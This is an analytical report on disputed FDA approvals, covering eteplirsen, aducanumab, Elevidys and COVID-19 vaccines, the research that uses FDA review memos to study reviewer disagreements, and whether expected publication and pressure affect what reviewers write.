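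The later evidence on this family of drugs is weak. One confirmatory trial tested both golodirsen and a third drug, casimersen. After 96 weeks, treated boys climbed four stairs an average of 0.05 steps per second faster than boys on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reports a p-value of 0.309, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 31% of the time if the drugs did nothing. Sarepta still applied for full approval, citing evidence from medical practice as support. In August, Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) announced that the FDA had accepted the applications for review. Unger had predicted in his appeal that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked.

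These results don't show that Unger reasoned well in 2016. The trial didn't test eteplirsen, and a drug can prove ineffective even when the evidence at the time justified the risk of approving it. Sarepta's second eteplirsen trial eventually treated 79 boys for 96 weeks, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register, but it had no blinding or randomization.

Other companies' drugs have since produced much more dystrophin. In one trial, a newer drug for the same mutations raised boys' dystrophin to 5.46% of normal after six months (NeurologyLive, 2025). This fits Unger's view that it was worth waiting for a stronger treatment, though his warning about comparing different laboratories' measurements applies here too.

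### Aducanumab: two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab, which Biogen and Eisai sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The companies tested it in two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each. In March 2019 they stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data came in, EMERGE looked positive.

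The trials used an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than patients on placebo, or 22% less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo.

The FDA's clinical reviewers called EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" in memos quoted by BioPharma Dive. They agreed that ENGAGE had failed but thought they could explain why. According to the Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*, ENGAGE may by chance have had a high share of patients whose disease progressed unusually fast, and changes to the dosing rules partway through may have affected the two trials differently.

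The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, did not accept this and recommended against approval, and the statisticians wanted a new trial. When two matching trials disagree, either result could be the fluke. The clinical reviewers found reasons to discount the failure only after they knew which trial had failed, and someone who looked equally hard for flaws in EMERGE, the successful trial, might have found some. The clinical reviewers' explanations could still be true, but testing them required another trial with the right dosing from the start.

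### The advisory committee and the switch to accelerated approval

The FDA published Massie's objections in November 2020, seven months before its decision, in the briefing document for its advisory committee. The statisticians were not given time to speak at the meeting, but Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the committee's members had read the statistical review beforehand and found it convincing. On the main question, ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

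The same documents drew attention to how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. In December, Public Citizen (2020) complained that the collaboration had compromised the review. It asked the FDA to remove Billy Dunn, the head of its neurology office, from his post during an investigation. It also asked the agency, in such cases, to assign reviewers who had not worked with the sponsor.

Over the next few months, senior officials gave up on ordinary approval and turned to the accelerated pathway, using amyloid removal as the surrogate endpoint. The advisory committee had never discussed this option, and an FDA official had indicated at its meeting that the agency wouldn't use it.

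The doubt about aducanumab was the reverse of the one about eteplirsen. The drug clearly had a large effect on amyloid, but it was uncertain whether removing amyloid helps patients, since other drugs that target it had repeatedly failed.

An internal council concluded that a benefit was "reasonably likely," and seven senior officials met on 26 April 2021 to discuss its view. Most supported approval and one abstained, according to Advisory Board (2021). Only the director of the biostatistics office argued for rejection. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June. That day, Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, thanked the committee's chair for its "candid discussion." Rappler reported that three of the committee's 11 members resigned, and one of them called the approval the "worst drug approval decision in recent US history."

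### What the June 2021 release added

On 22 June the FDA posted three memos, announced in its *Aduhelm (aducanumab) Summary Review Memorandum Now Available* (2021). They were the neurology office's summary review and statements of agreement from Stein and from the center director, Patrizia Cavazzoni. All three were by people who supported approval. The full statistical review and the clinical pharmacology and medical reviews followed about a week later, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2021).

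The statisticians' dissent over Aduhelm was therefore already known when the memos were released. MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm* presented the release as evidence of deep division, but the memos also showed that every other office that reviewed the application had supported approval.

The more useful material concerned the new argument for accelerated approval, which outsiders had never seen. Stein conceded that the clinical evidence was "short of what we would require for standard approval." FDA staff relied on a link between greater amyloid removal and slower decline. The link was fairly consistent across groups of patients but weaker across individuals. This is a serious weakness, because patients who lose more amyloid should generally do better if removing it helps, and a higher-dose group can differ from a placebo group in other ways.

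Readers could also see which evidence they couldn't check. The FDA did not publish the analysis of six other amyloid drugs that its staff had relied on. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, the FDA also answered the committee's criticisms with data from two drugs it had not yet approved, Lilly's donanemab and Biogen and Eisai's BAN2401. Using another company's unfinished program to support a drug is unusual, and the committee had no chance to respond.

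Publishing the statisticians' case against aducanumab before the FDA's decision may have had more effect than publication afterward, which did not reverse the approval. The advisory committee read their case and voted overwhelmingly against the drug. The FDA then dropped standard approval and used a pathway that required Biogen to run another trial. Officials might have done this anyway, since the statisticians were making the same case inside the agency. Still, this is the best evidence in the four disputes that a published dissent influenced a decision, and any influence it had came from outsiders being able to read it before the FDA decided.

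### The congressional inquiry

On 25 June 2021, three days after the first memos appeared, the chairs of two U.S. House committees announced an investigation of aducanumab's approval and price. Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year. The memos probably weren't the main reason for the investigation, because the resignations and the price had already caused an uproar. But the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) cited both the advisory committee's vote and the statisticians' internal concerns in their report, published in December 2022.

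The investigators obtained records that were not in the approval package. The House Oversight Committee released notes from a "collaborative workstream," a series of working meetings between the FDA and Biogen. The FDA's list for a July 2019 meeting included Dunn and the leader of the biostatistics team. The committee also released part of an internal FDA review of its contacts with Biogen, dated 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval.

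The investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the 12 months from July 2019. They could not determine the full number because the FDA had not kept proper records of informal contacts. They criticized the collaboration as atypical.

The approval package let outsiders follow the argument about the two trials, but it did not show how the FDA had become so closely involved in the sponsor's case. Congress could find that out because it can demand documents from both the FDA and the sponsor. Review memos record the reviewers' conclusions about the evidence, but they are a poor guide to what happened in meetings with the company.

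In 2022 Medicare restricted its coverage of aducanumab mostly to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. Emerson (2022), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease*, had already pointed to a marked rise in Medicare's insurance rates as one effect of the approval. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug for what it described as business reasons. It ended the confirmatory trial early, so the conflict between the EMERGE and ENGAGE results remains unresolved.

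Some later evidence favors the officials who supported approval. BAN2401, now called lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. The FDA gave it full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. These results make it more plausible that removing amyloid helps a little, but they don't refute Massie's objection that two trials of aducanumab contradicted each other.

### Elevidys: overruling the staff twice

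Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a gene therapy for Duchenne that makes muscle cells produce a miniature form of dystrophin. In a randomized trial of 41 boys aged four to seven, treated boys scored only 0.8 points better than boys on placebo on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Among the 16 boys aged four and five, the difference was about 2.5 points.

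In 2023 the clinical, statistical and clinical pharmacology teams all recommended a complete response letter, according to the Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Elevidys*. They considered the analyses of the youngest boys exploratory and therefore insufficient. This is a standard objection, because a researcher who divides a failed trial into enough groups will often find one in which the drug seems to work. The reviewers also doubted that the amount of miniature dystrophin could predict a benefit, because the protein is engineered and doesn't exist in nature.

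The advisory committee had voted 8–6 in favor of accelerated approval. Peter Marks, the director of the biologics center, agreed and approved the therapy for four- and five-year-olds on 22 June 2023. His *Center Director Decisional Memo* lists the staff reviews he read before deciding. FDAnews' *CBER Director Says Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Deserved Accelerated Approval* reports his view that the data as a whole linked the protein to better outcomes. BioPharma Dive reported that the memo became public the next day, so readers soon learned that Marks had overruled his reviewers.

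The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, also missed its main goal. Among 125 boys, the treated group scored 0.65 points better than the placebo group (p = 0.24). The reviewers concluded that Elevidys had not shown a clinical benefit. Marks pointed to other measures that favored the therapy, such as how fast the boys could stand up from the floor. The Pink Sheet's *Déjà Vu* describes his argument as an appeal to the "totality of evidence." In June 2024, Marks granted full approval for patients aged four and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

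The clinical reviewers recorded their disagreement in their own memo, so readers could compare their interpretation of EMBARK with the explanation in Marks's second *Center Director Decisional Memo*. Public Citizen quotes the reviewers' statement that Marks was approving the application "by overriding" the staff. The main question was how much weight to give secondary measures when the primary one fails. Statisticians are usually wary of relying on them, because a trial has many and some will look good by chance. But several of EMBARK's secondary results were in the same direction, and a single movement score can miss real changes in a slowly progressing disease.

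The 2023 memos were public for a year before the 2024 decision, and critics had them, so publication had a real chance to influence the outcome. Marks nevertheless went further in 2024 than he had in 2023.

In 2025, two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. The therapy is no longer available to patients who can't walk, though Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) is testing whether giving an immune-suppressing drug first would make it safe enough to offer them again. The deaths are a strong reason to reconsider the 2024 decision, but they don't show that the reviewers foresaw them, since the published dispute was mainly about whether the therapy worked.

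Sarepta has also reported longer-term results, which the patient group PPMD (2026) described in January. The results come from comparing treated boys with untreated boys from other studies, matched on characteristics such as age and steroid use. Such comparisons can mislead if the groups differ in unmeasured ways, which was also one of the reviewers' concerns about eteplirsen.

### COVID-19 vaccines: a stricter center director

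Vinay Prasad became director of the biologics center in May 2025. That month the center ruled on two COVID-19 vaccines, Novavax's Nuvaxovid and Moderna's mNEXSPIKE. The staff wanted to approve both for everyone aged 12 or older. Prasad limited both approvals to people aged 65 or older and to those aged 12 to 64 with at least one condition that put them at higher risk.

Novavax had tested its vaccine on about 30,000 adults early in the pandemic and found it prevented about 90% of symptomatic cases. Moderna had compared its new vaccine with its older one in about 11,400 people and found roughly 9% fewer cases with the new one. The staff concluded from the trials and the safety data that the benefits outweighed the risks across the whole age range.

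Prasad objected that circumstances had changed. By 2025 most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection, and severe illness had become much less common. The remaining benefit to a healthy young person might be so small that rare harms, such as heart inflammation, could outweigh it. Neither trial could show whether they did, because Novavax's took place when few people had any immunity and Moderna's had no placebo group. The staff could reply that the FDA had years of experience with COVID-19 vaccines and that a small benefit can still exceed a very small risk.

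The memos appeared in early July 2025. Prasad had already set out his general policy, with Makary, in a medical journal in May. Readers learned from the memos that the scientists who had reviewed these two vaccines disagreed with the policy, and why. Publication didn't change the policy, and in August the FDA put similar limits on the updated vaccines for the coming season.

Prasad overruled his staff to restrict access to a vaccine, whereas Woodcock and Marks had overruled theirs to expand access to a drug. The public could read about Prasad's dispute only because he narrowed the approvals instead of refusing them.

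## What outside researchers have learned from the memos

Eteplirsen, aducanumab, Elevidys and the COVID-19 vaccines are famous cases, so they can't show how often FDA staff disagree or whether disputed drugs turn out worse than others. To answer those questions, researchers have to read large numbers of review packages, including many for drugs that nobody argued about. Other researchers have used the memos to check what companies and the FDA told doctors, which they can often do whether or not the staff agreed with each other.

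### Who disagrees, and about what

MacGregor and colleagues found disagreements in 42 of 174 packages. The rate was fairly steady from year to year, ranging from 17% of 2011 approvals to 28% of 2012 approvals, based on their list of drugs.

MacGregor extracted the data and discussed uncertain cases with two or three colleagues. They don't report having a second person code the same packages independently, which would have shown how much the result depends on one reader's judgment. For example, the reader has to judge whether a statistician who "has concerns" about a trial is disagreeing with a physician who has none.

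Their 155 instances break down as follows:

| Party | All instances | Over approval itself | Of these, against approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division director | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Medical reviewers | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Cross-discipline team leader | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| Office director | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Statistics | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Clinical pharmacology | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Pediatrics | 5 | 0 | 0 |
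| Chemistry | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nonclinical pharmacology | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Inspections and regulatory issues | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk management | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 155 | 41 | 16 |

The table seems to count each side of a dispute separately, so there were probably far fewer than 155 disputes. The last column also leaves out reviewers who opposed a drug that their own discipline supported. Safety specialists took part in 12 instances, but only one concerned approval. They mostly argued about who should get the drug and on what conditions.

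The 24% figure is best read as a minimum. It includes only disagreements that someone wrote down, that the FDA left unredacted, and that MacGregor found. If a third of the packages with a real disagreement contained no trace of it, the true rate would be 36%. MacGregor could also have counted some differences of emphasis as disagreements, but that would have to have happened often to outweigh the disagreements that staff settled in meetings or drafts.

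### Disputed drugs had fewer safety actions later

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, followed up the same 174 drugs and found that safety actions were less common for disputed drugs. They looked for new or stronger warnings on the label, FDA safety communications, and withdrawals for safety reasons. At least one such action followed for 38.1% of the drugs with a recorded disagreement and 62.1% of those without one. If dissenters often spotted dangers that their managers ignored, the disputed drugs should have had more safety problems once they were on the market.

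These percentages correspond to the following counts, which are reconstructed and add up to the 98 drugs with safety actions that Eadie and colleagues report:

| | Later safety action | No later safety action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| No disagreement | 82 | 50 | 132 |
| Total | 98 | 76 | 174 |

The risk ratio is (16 ÷ 42) ÷ (82 ÷ 132), or 0.61. If the disputed drugs had had safety actions at the same rate as the others, the count would have been about 26 instead of 16, so the finding depends on roughly ten drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.92, so the true difference could be anywhere from very large to small. The standard formula gives exactly this interval from the raw counts, so the ratio is almost certainly unadjusted for differences between the two groups of drugs.

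Disputed drugs were also more likely to have a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, from the day of approval. About 20 of the disputed drugs (47.7%) had one, compared with about 41 of the others (31.1%), a risk ratio of 1.53 (95% CI 1.02 to 2.30).

Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreements may lead the FDA to take precautions early, which leaves fewer to take later. This is plausible. For example, if a reviewer objects to a drug's effect on the liver, the director might approve it with a boxed warning that the FDA would otherwise have added three years later. The FDA also attached extra conditions to 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute, which fits this explanation.

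### Other explanations

An obviously dangerous drug may lead to both internal dissent and a boxed warning. In that case the FDA would have added the warning even if nobody had dissented, so it would be a mistake to attribute the warning to the dissent.

Boxed warnings also can't account for the whole gap. About 52% of the disputed drugs had no boxed warning at approval, compared with 69% of the others. Even if a boxed warning made every later safety action unnecessary, the risk ratio would be 52 ÷ 69, or about 0.76, but the actual ratio was 0.61. Chance or milder precautions, such as narrower labels, could explain the rest.

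Another possible reason the undisputed group had more safety actions is that it contained a larger share of cancer drugs. Going by the list of drugs, only about 7 of the 46 cancer drugs (15%) had a recorded disagreement, compared with 35 of the other 128 (27%). Many cancer drugs go through expedited programs, and Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, cite evidence that drugs approved through these programs have more safety events after approval. Comparing cancer drugs only with each other could show whether this helps explain the difference.

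Doctors may also prescribe disputed drugs less, especially if the label is narrow or carries a frightening warning, which makes rare harms harder to find. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, about five cases should occur among 50,000 patients. With only 5,000 patients, there is a 61% chance of seeing no cases.

Unequal follow-up is a weaker explanation, because the average approval year for disputed drugs differs from that for other drugs by only about two months. Much later approval would have left less time for problems with the disputed drugs to emerge.

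A bigger problem is that the number of safety actions is a poor measure of harm, because it counts changes in what the FDA tells people. A drug that starts with a strong warning and injures 100 patients can have fewer safety actions than one that starts with no warning and injures ten. The count also depends heavily on how safety actions are defined. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, by Ramachandran and Ross, covered novel drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. According to the medical publication AJMC, 23.2% of the 560 drugs in that study had at least one safety action, compared with 56.3% in the study by Eadie and colleagues.

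So this doesn't show that dissent made these drugs safer. Nor does it show that the dissenters were wrong, because many of them weren't objecting to safety. For example, a lack of new safety warnings doesn't refute a statistician's argument that a drug doesn't work.

The memos would allow a better test, because a reviewer who objects to a risk has to name it. Researchers could list the risks reviewers raised, check whether the first label warned about each one, and see whether later safety actions concerned the same risks.

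### Celecoxib and Vioxx

The best-known use of FDA reviews by outsiders did not involve internal dissent. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause bleeding stomach ulcers, and celecoxib (Celebrex) was supposed to be gentler. In September 2000, the medical journal JAMA published results from the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), a trial of about 8,000 patients. *Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib* reported six months of results and concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than ibuprofen or diclofenac. The manufacturer funded the trial, and according to Herder and colleagues, the authors were its employees and consultants.

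Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared the published CLASS article with the FDA's documents. CLASS was really two trials, one comparing celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 15 months and the other comparing it with diclofenac for up to 12 months. The main outcome in the protocols was ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction), and the article added milder symptomatic ulcers. The protocols also allowed the company to claim a difference only if celecoxib did better than the two older drugs combined and better than each one separately.

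Celecoxib failed by those rules. Patients had similar numbers of complications on all the drugs, and almost all the complications in the second half of the trials were in patients taking celecoxib. The company had these results when the authors submitted the article.

The authors defended the six-month cutoff by saying that many patients dropped out after that point, and that more of the patients at high risk of complications left the groups taking the older drugs. Jüni and colleagues replied that withdrawals rose gradually, with no jump after six months. That seems a good answer, because dropout was already severe by six months. Only 57% of the patients had received six months of treatment, so if dropout biased the full results, it could have biased the published ones too.

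The Therapeutics Initiative (2002), a drug information group at the University of British Columbia, used the FDA reviews to work out how patients fared overall. Complicated ulcers affected 0.5% of patients on celecoxib and 0.6% on the older drugs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other serious adverse events affected 5.8% of patients on celecoxib and 4.8% on the older drugs, so those on celecoxib may have been slightly worse off.

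Few doctors seem to have noticed the bias in CLASS. The manufacturer or others bought about 30,000 reprints of the original article, and at least 169 later articles cited it. In December 2001, when the FDA's reviews had been online for most of the year, Jüni and colleagues asked 58 physicians at a workshop in Switzerland about the trial, and most didn't know that it was seriously biased.

Herder and colleagues use CLASS to show why the FDA should keep publishing individual reviews. CLASS is a good example, but the reviews that the Therapeutics Initiative cites came from material the FDA had posted for an advisory committee meeting, not from an approval package. The meeting was about a supplement for a drug already on the market, and today the three-request rule would apply to the package for such a supplement.

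The FDA posted a review of rofecoxib (Vioxx) for the same meeting. In the drug's main trial, patients taking rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, or one extra heart attack for every 250 patients. The journal article had attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. But the Therapeutics Initiative found from the FDA's data that serious adverse events overall were more common on rofecoxib (9.3% against 7.8%), and published this more than two years before Merck withdrew the drug. Researchers also use FDA records to find trials and results that never appeared in a journal. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such omissions, cites both drugs as examples.

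### Doubts that never reach the label

In 2009, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth argued that doctors rarely see what FDA reviewers learn about a drug, because much of it never gets onto the label. They concluded that "we need to disseminate what is already known" (Dartmouth Medical School, 2009). CBS News' *Key Drug Facts Often Left off FDA Labels* gave two of their examples. The sleeping pill Lunesta helped people fall asleep only 15 minutes faster, and a higher dose of the bone drug Zometa could damage cancer patients' kidneys and raise their risk of death.

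A more recent study, *New Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), compared FDA reviews with drug labels for the 52 new cancer drugs that the agency approved from 2019 to 2022. The team, led by Avi Cherla of the London School of Economics, searched the reviews for every uncertainty FDA reviewers had noted about the clinical trials. They treated an uncertainty as important if the FDA also listed it in its benefit-risk framework, a standard summary of the reasons for a decision. Caffrey (2025) reports in *Many Uncertainties With New Cancer Drugs Don’t Make it to FDA Label* that reviewers noted 213 uncertainties and that the labels mentioned 56 of them (26%). The labels mentioned 51 of the 107 important ones (48%).

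So the labels covered only about 5 of the other 106. That is probably right, because a label that listed every reviewer's doubt would be too long to use. Leaving out half the important ones is harder to defend, since the FDA had already identified them and written them up in a short table. Common doubts included whether the results would apply to ordinary patients, whether they would last, and how to interpret trials with no comparison group.

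This method works only if reviewers write down their doubts, but they don't have to do so in separate reviews. The sample almost certainly included Balversa, whose package has a single multidiscipline review. Researchers can still find uncertainties in such a document, though they may not be able to tell who raised them. *Reporting of Clinical Trial Uncertainties With New Cancer Drugs in Journal Publications* (2025) applied the same approach to journal articles and treatment guidelines.

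### When the FDA changed its mind

Perrine Janiaud of Stanford and her colleagues found 22 drugs approved from 2013 to 2018 that the FDA had first rejected because of doubts about effectiveness (reported in Schneider 2021, *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA’s ‘close call’ approvals*). They read the rejection letter in each drug's package to see what was wrong, then read the rest of the package to see how the problem was resolved.

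In 15 cases the sponsor supplied something new, such as another trial, corrected data or a new subgroup analysis. In the other seven, the FDA approved the drug after reviewing the same evidence again. The first decision may have been wrong, and a sponsor has to be able to argue that it was. But some decisions changed when a different division took over the drug, which suggests that the result depended partly on who reviewed it.

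Janiaud and colleagues also found that no decision memo referred to the reasoning behind other approvals. In two cases the sponsor cited the FDA's own past decisions, which tipped the decision toward approval. The researchers proposed a searchable database of past decisions so staff could find similar cases. This is sensible, though it could also give bad precedents more influence.

The study has the usual bias toward approved drugs, so it can show how 22 sponsors won approval after a rejection but not how many others tried the same arguments and failed.

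### The inspector general's audit

Nearly all this research depends on what the FDA chooses or is required to publish. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) can see more. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) used the FDA's administrative files for 24 accelerated approvals to look for the kinds of problems that had surfaced with aducanumab.

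In the memos, FDA reviewers raised concerns about aducanumab, eteplirsen, and hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena), a drug meant to prevent premature births. The Makena reviewers needed three rounds of review to agree. The statistician worried about the lack of a second trial but eventually accepted that the company could run one after approval. That trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew its approval of the drug in 2023.

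The three problem cases among the 24 drugs can't be used to estimate how often accelerated approvals go wrong, because all three were among ten drugs the investigators picked after people they interviewed called the approvals concerning. The investigators chose the other 14 at random and found nothing worrying, but that is a small sample. If 7% of approvals involve a dispute over whether to approve the drug, as MacGregor and colleagues found for novel drugs, a random sample of 14 would contain no such disputes more than a third of the time.

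The audit also counted a disagreement only if a reviewer filed a formal dispute or concluded that the FDA should not approve the drug. Yet HHS OIG describes a reviewer of another Duchenne drug who saw no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by earlier approvals, including eteplirsen's. The investigators listed that drug among the 21 without disagreements, so the reviewer's serious doubts appear in the memo but not in the statistics.

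Access to internal files revealed more about meetings than about dissent, because the objections to eteplirsen and aducanumab were already public. But even full access can't recover information that nobody put in the files. The investigators counted 152 meetings between the FDA and sponsors, and for 24% of them the files contained only a passing reference, with no minutes or summary. For aducanumab, they found records of 5 meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, although the congressional investigation had counted at least 40.

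HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application, possibly including when a review team can't reach consensus. The council is a group of senior officials from across the agency. The FDA refused, arguing that this would waste the time of leaders from other centers and could disqualify them from hearing a later appeal. It preferred to consult leaders within the center reviewing the application. On 18 May 2026, HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented. It closed a second one, on keeping better records of meetings, as implemented.

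### Public packages and internal records

Most of these studies used documents that anyone can download:

| Study | Records | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| MacGregor and colleagues, on disagreements | Approval packages | Yes |
| Eadie and colleagues, on later safety actions | Approval packages and FDA safety actions | Yes |
| Jüni and colleagues, on CLASS | FDA reviews and the journal article | Yes |
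| *New Cancer Drug Approvals*, on missing doubts | FDA reviews and labels | Yes |
| Janiaud and colleagues, on reversed rejections | Approval packages, including rejection letters | Yes, though FDA statisticians took part |
| HHS OIG, on accelerated approvals | Administrative files | No |

The 2015 comparison of rejection letters with company press releases also needed internal records.

Outsiders know much less about why senior officials overrule their staff. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) screened more than 10,000 records from 1990 onward and found 15 studies of influences such as politics, company size and media attention. Ten of them mainly measured how fast the FDA approved drugs. The memos may not help much here, because an official who gives in to pressure from a senator is unlikely to say so in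 the summary review.

### Reading thousands of pages

Anyone can download a package, but reading it takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues note that the reviews run to hundreds of pages with complex formatting. Older ones are often scanned images, so a keyword search finds nothing until someone converts them to text. Drugs@FDA is useful for looking up a particular drug, but not for finding every package in which a statistician opposed approval. Redactions can hide the subject of an argument, especially in manufacturing. Even when nothing is redacted, the FDA may not present the data in the form a researcher needs. For example, the Therapeutics Initiative couldn't report the two CLASS trials separately because the FDA reviews combined their celecoxib patients.

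Researchers also disagree about which format is best. *Predicting Regulatory Product Approvals*, which converted FDA benefit-risk tables into scores, had to leave out 35 products whose reviews had no table. It recommended that all FDA directors switch to a single multidisciplinary review and use standard medical terms for risks, so that researchers could find patterns more easily. Herder and colleagues want nearly the opposite. Standard tables make counting easier but are less useful than separate memos for finding out what one reviewer thought.

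Language models could now do much of the reading. In *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025) tested the related task of accurately summarizing the uncertainties about ten cancer drugs. Finding disagreements would be somewhat different, because the model would be given the review package and could quote the passage where each reviewer made a recommendation. A person could then check each quotation in a minute or two instead of searching 600 pages.

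The 174 packages from 2011 to 2015 would be a good place to start, since researchers already know of 42 with disagreements. A second search would also help show how many the first one missed. Suppose a model found disagreements in 40 packages, including 32 of MacGregor's 42, or about 76%. If it was equally good at finding the ones MacGregor missed, its 40 would be about 76% of the total, so the total would be about 53 packages, or 30% of the 174. The true number would probably be higher still, because both searches would tend to miss the same vaguely worded objections.

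## Whether expected publication changes what reviewers write

When FDA reviewers write a memo about a new drug, they know that the public will probably be able to read it if the agency approves the drug. If this makes them hide their doubts, researchers who study the memos are counting only the disagreements that reviewers were willing to make public.

Publication could improve the memos by giving statisticians a good reason to check their analyses before other statisticians do. A center director who expects journalists to read a dissent also has a good reason to answer it, and may hesitate to overrule staff without a convincing explanation.

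But the statistician might also leave an awkward objection out of the memo and raise it only in a meeting, or exaggerate it in the memo because investors and patient groups will read it. James Madison thought publicity would have made members of the 1787 Constitutional Convention reluctant to give their true opinions, and courts protect agencies' internal advice for much the same reason.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, summarizes the economic theory. People who care what outsiders think of their ability work harder when outsiders can see the work. If they are unsure of their ability, they also tend to agree with their colleagues, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. Confident people may instead exaggerate their disagreements to look clever. So we can't tell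 from theory alone whether publication makes advice better or worse.

### What FDA scientists say about pressure

Nobody seems to have measured whether expected publication changes what FDA reviewers write. Publication was common before it became mandatory, so reviewers' expectations didn't change on a single date. The nearest evidence comes from surveys in which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked FDA scientists about pressure and retaliation. The figures below come from LabOnline's *Survey finds FDA scientists pressured to exclude and alter findings*, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Voices of Scientists at the FDA*, and The Rose Sheet's *FDA Scientists Give Leadership High Marks; Some Worry About Industry Influence*.

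| Survey | Sent to | Replies | What respondents said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,918 | 997 (17%) | 40% feared retaliation for voicing safety concerns in public |
| 2011 | 7,043 | 997 (14%) | 244 couldn't openly express concerns about the agency's work without fear of retaliation; 582 said their direct supervisor stands behind scientists who take controversial positions |
| 2018 | 9,378 | 354 (3.8%) | 65% said their direct supervisors back them on politically contentious positions |

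In 2011, about a quarter of respondents were afraid to speak openly, but more than twice as many trusted their supervisor to support controversial views.

The surveys' response rates are too low to show how common fear is. If everyone who didn't answer the 2011 survey was unafraid, only about 3.5% of the scientists who received it were afraid. But frightened scientists may be less likely to answer. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees that co-sponsored the 2006 survey, suggested that few scientists answered a later one because it went to their government email addresses. The surveys also covered scientists who work on food, tobacco and medical devices, many of whom never review a drug.

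The Union of Concerned Scientists' *2011 Survey of FDA Scientists Essay Excerpts* (2012) illustrates the pressure reviewers can face. One drug center scientist had to give managers a special briefing several times when recommending against a product, but never when recommending approval. The same scientist had often heard that senior managers didn't want to deal with a dispute. A scientist at the biologics center complained that managers frequently insisted on changes to reviewers' conclusions. By contrast, another scientist at that center described a team that opposed a product despite a public outcry, and said the FDA held off until the company sent more data. The Union chose these comments from a self-selected sample, so they are only examples.

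A few respondents also wrote about openness. One wanted managers who decide against the science to explain why in a memo "AND SIGN THEIR NAMES." A device center scientist asked for a clear way to share evaluations with the public, "including the airing of differences." Another complained that the FDA had released documents without training or notifying the staff. The agency could fix that problem without publishing less.

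### Layoffs and faster reviews since 2025

FDA staff have had more reason to be cautious since 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after layoffs and early retirements, with no settled leadership. In Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), Michael Blum and Edward Rubin write that the Trump administration has forced out experienced career scientists. Blum is a former FDA medical reviewer who was deputy director of a drug safety office until 2023, and Rubin is a law professor.

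Blum and Rubin also criticize a new voucher program that lets some companies get approval in as little as one or two months. A reviewer on that schedule has little time to write a careful dissent. The drug center's urgent appeal procedure takes about ten weeks, so the FDA could approve a drug before an appeal ended.

It is unclear whether staff now record fewer disagreements. Reviewers at the biologics center still disagreed with Prasad in writing over COVID-19 vaccines in May 2025, soon after the spring layoffs. But that was early in his tenure, and some of the people most willing to object may have left since.

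### Fear of superiors and fear of publication

Most of the pressure reported in the surveys comes from managers, who can read a reviewer's memo whether or not the FDA publishes it. Keeping the memo secret wouldn't protect the reviewer from a hostile division director, and the director could ignore the objection more easily if no outsider would see it. However, publication could make a director angrier, since a published dissent can be embarrassing.

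The reviewer declined to comment on Woodcock's reading of the eteplirsen literature because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. Keeping the reviews secret wouldn't have removed that reason for staying silent.

Publication adds readers whom a reviewer might fear, including sponsors, patients' families and future employers. Nearly a quarter of the respondents in 2011 had previously worked for a regulated industry or a group representing one. A reviewer who hopes to return to a drug company might not want a reputation for opposing its products. None of the reported survey questions covered this, so we don't know how much it matters.

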